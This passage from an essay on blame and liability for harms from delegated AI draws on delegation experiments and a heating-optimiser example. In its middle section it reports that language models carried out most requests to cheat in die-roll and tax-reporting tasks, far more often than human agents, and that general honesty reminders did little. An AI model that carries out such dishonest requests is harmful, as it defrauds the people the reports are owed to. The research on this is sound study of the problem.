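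Removing the AI from the list of parties that can be blamed doesn't guarantee that the company behind it will pay more. One juror at first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the juror could no longer blame the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%. Where courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, a victim who lost £20,000 would receive £3,000 less as a result.

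### What a vague objective makes easier

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what people ask for when they delegate. They showed people ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one US cent for each point they reported. Reporting all ten rolls honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them.

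| Who reported the rolls | What the person had to do | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Enter each number | 95% |
| Program following rules | State what to report for each number rolled | About 75% |
| Program learning from examples | Choose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| Program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

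Another study let 596 people choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar. The lowest figure is probably due in part to the design of the dial, which had seven settings, only one of which counted as honest. Somebody who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. Random choice is a weaker explanation for the drop from rules to examples, because somebody picking at random among the three sets of examples would be honest a third of the time, while random rules would almost never be honest.

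Köbis and colleagues think people want to see themselves as honest and want others to see them that way too. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has to spell out a lie, while turning a dial towards profit lets them get a false report from the program without spelling one out. Nobody in this task could punish the participants, so fear of punishment can't explain the difference in their behaviour.

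Instructions in ordinary language produced results closer to those for rules. When 390 people wrote instructions, about 25% asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask machines for it significantly more often than people. Still, ordinary language lets people hint at what they want. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

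The agents differed much more than the instructions did. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to several language models and to 975 people, who earned a bonus for reporting what the writer had wanted. They also ran a similar experiment in which people declared income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. An explicit ban at the end of the user's message reduced the models' cheating most. In the die task, cheating was still the most common response from three of the four models when they were given general reminders about honesty.

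Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the percentages suggest that a human agent can act as a check on the person giving instructions. A caretaker who hears a hint that the empty flats could go cold may refuse, even if he loses something by refusing.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants left about 41% of their decisions to a language model when others couldn't tell, but payoffs were about the same as when people knew they were dealing with a person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating increased cooperation in a game where a group tries to avoid a shared loss.

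### Unforeseen or conveniently unspecified

The people who chose dishonest examples probably foresaw the dishonest reports, even though they hadn't specified them. When Köbis and colleagues showed the same examples to a separate group, that group's most common predictions of the program's behaviour were correct.

Two managers could likewise type "make the bill as small as possible" for different reasons. One is unaware of the danger because she has never thought about frozen pipes. The other is evasive. She wonders whether the optimiser will stop heating the empty flats, suspects that this would be bad for the pipes, and decides not to ask. If the software had prompted both of them beforehand to say whether it could leave those flats unheated in a frost, the unaware manager would have been glad of the question. The evasive manager would have preferred not to answer, because "no" would reduce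 her savings and "yes" would make the risk plainly her decision.

Judged by what each believed, only the evasive manager knowingly took a risk. But after a flood, both will say the risk never occurred to them. Courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which is why LASST's complaint against OpenAI mentions "willful blindness", but someone still has to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

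A rule that excuses everybody who didn't foresee a harm therefore gives people a reason to set vague objectives and avoid asking questions. Strict liability removes this incentive because a court doesn't have to determine what the manager had in mind. Attribution under UNCITRAL's Article 7 does the same, at least for contracts. Both rules also apply to managers who were simply unaware of the risk, and to careful managers who hired engineers.

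The maker could deal with some of this more easily by designing the product differently. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A heating optimiser could refuse to start until its user had entered a minimum temperature for empty flats. Having to enter one would make the unaware manager think about cold flats, and the evasive manager would have to put a number on record. This requirement wouldn't prevent the trick with the thermometers, because the maker can only ask about dangers it has thought of.

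People can also avoid saying exactly what they want by choosing an agent whose record suggests it will do it. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent by its past reports of die rolls, participants preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. A manager who buys whichever optimiser has produced the lowest bills, without asking how, may be doing something similar.

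### Whether the effects should decide

Choosing a rule by its effects means relying on experiments in which, unlike in the flood, nobody faced an outcome they had never imagined. The players in Zurich knew both possible splits, and the people who delegated puzzles knew that the answer would be right or wrong. The stakes were also small, with at most 25 cents to gain from cheating at dice and average earnings of about 23 Swiss francs in the Zurich sessions with punishment. A manager who could lose £20,000 or her job might ask more questions, or she might try harder to shift the blame to somebody else.

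The experiments don't settle how much blame people deserve. Michael Moore, who thinks that results affect how much blame someone deserves, could cite the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, where most people said that results should count. Enoch and Marmor could reply that such reactions are unreliable. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants blamed the user 22 points less when the story described one AI system as two components, and it is hard to see how that description could change what the user deserved.

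People who think blame should not depend on results can still use this research. If results distort judgement even among people who try to ignore them, an investigator could ask an engineer to assess the manager's settings before revealing whether a pipe froze. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey similarly suggest re-examining it from the decision-maker's point of view at the time.

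The effects of holding someone responsible are a better basis for deciding who pays than for deciding who deserves blame. Blame works partly because the person blamed thinks she may deserve it. If the careful manager knew that people were blaming her only to encourage other managers, she would have little reason to feel guilty, and the others might stop taking such blame seriously. Compensation works without her agreement, because paying £20,000 costs her the same whether or not she thinks she did anything wrong.
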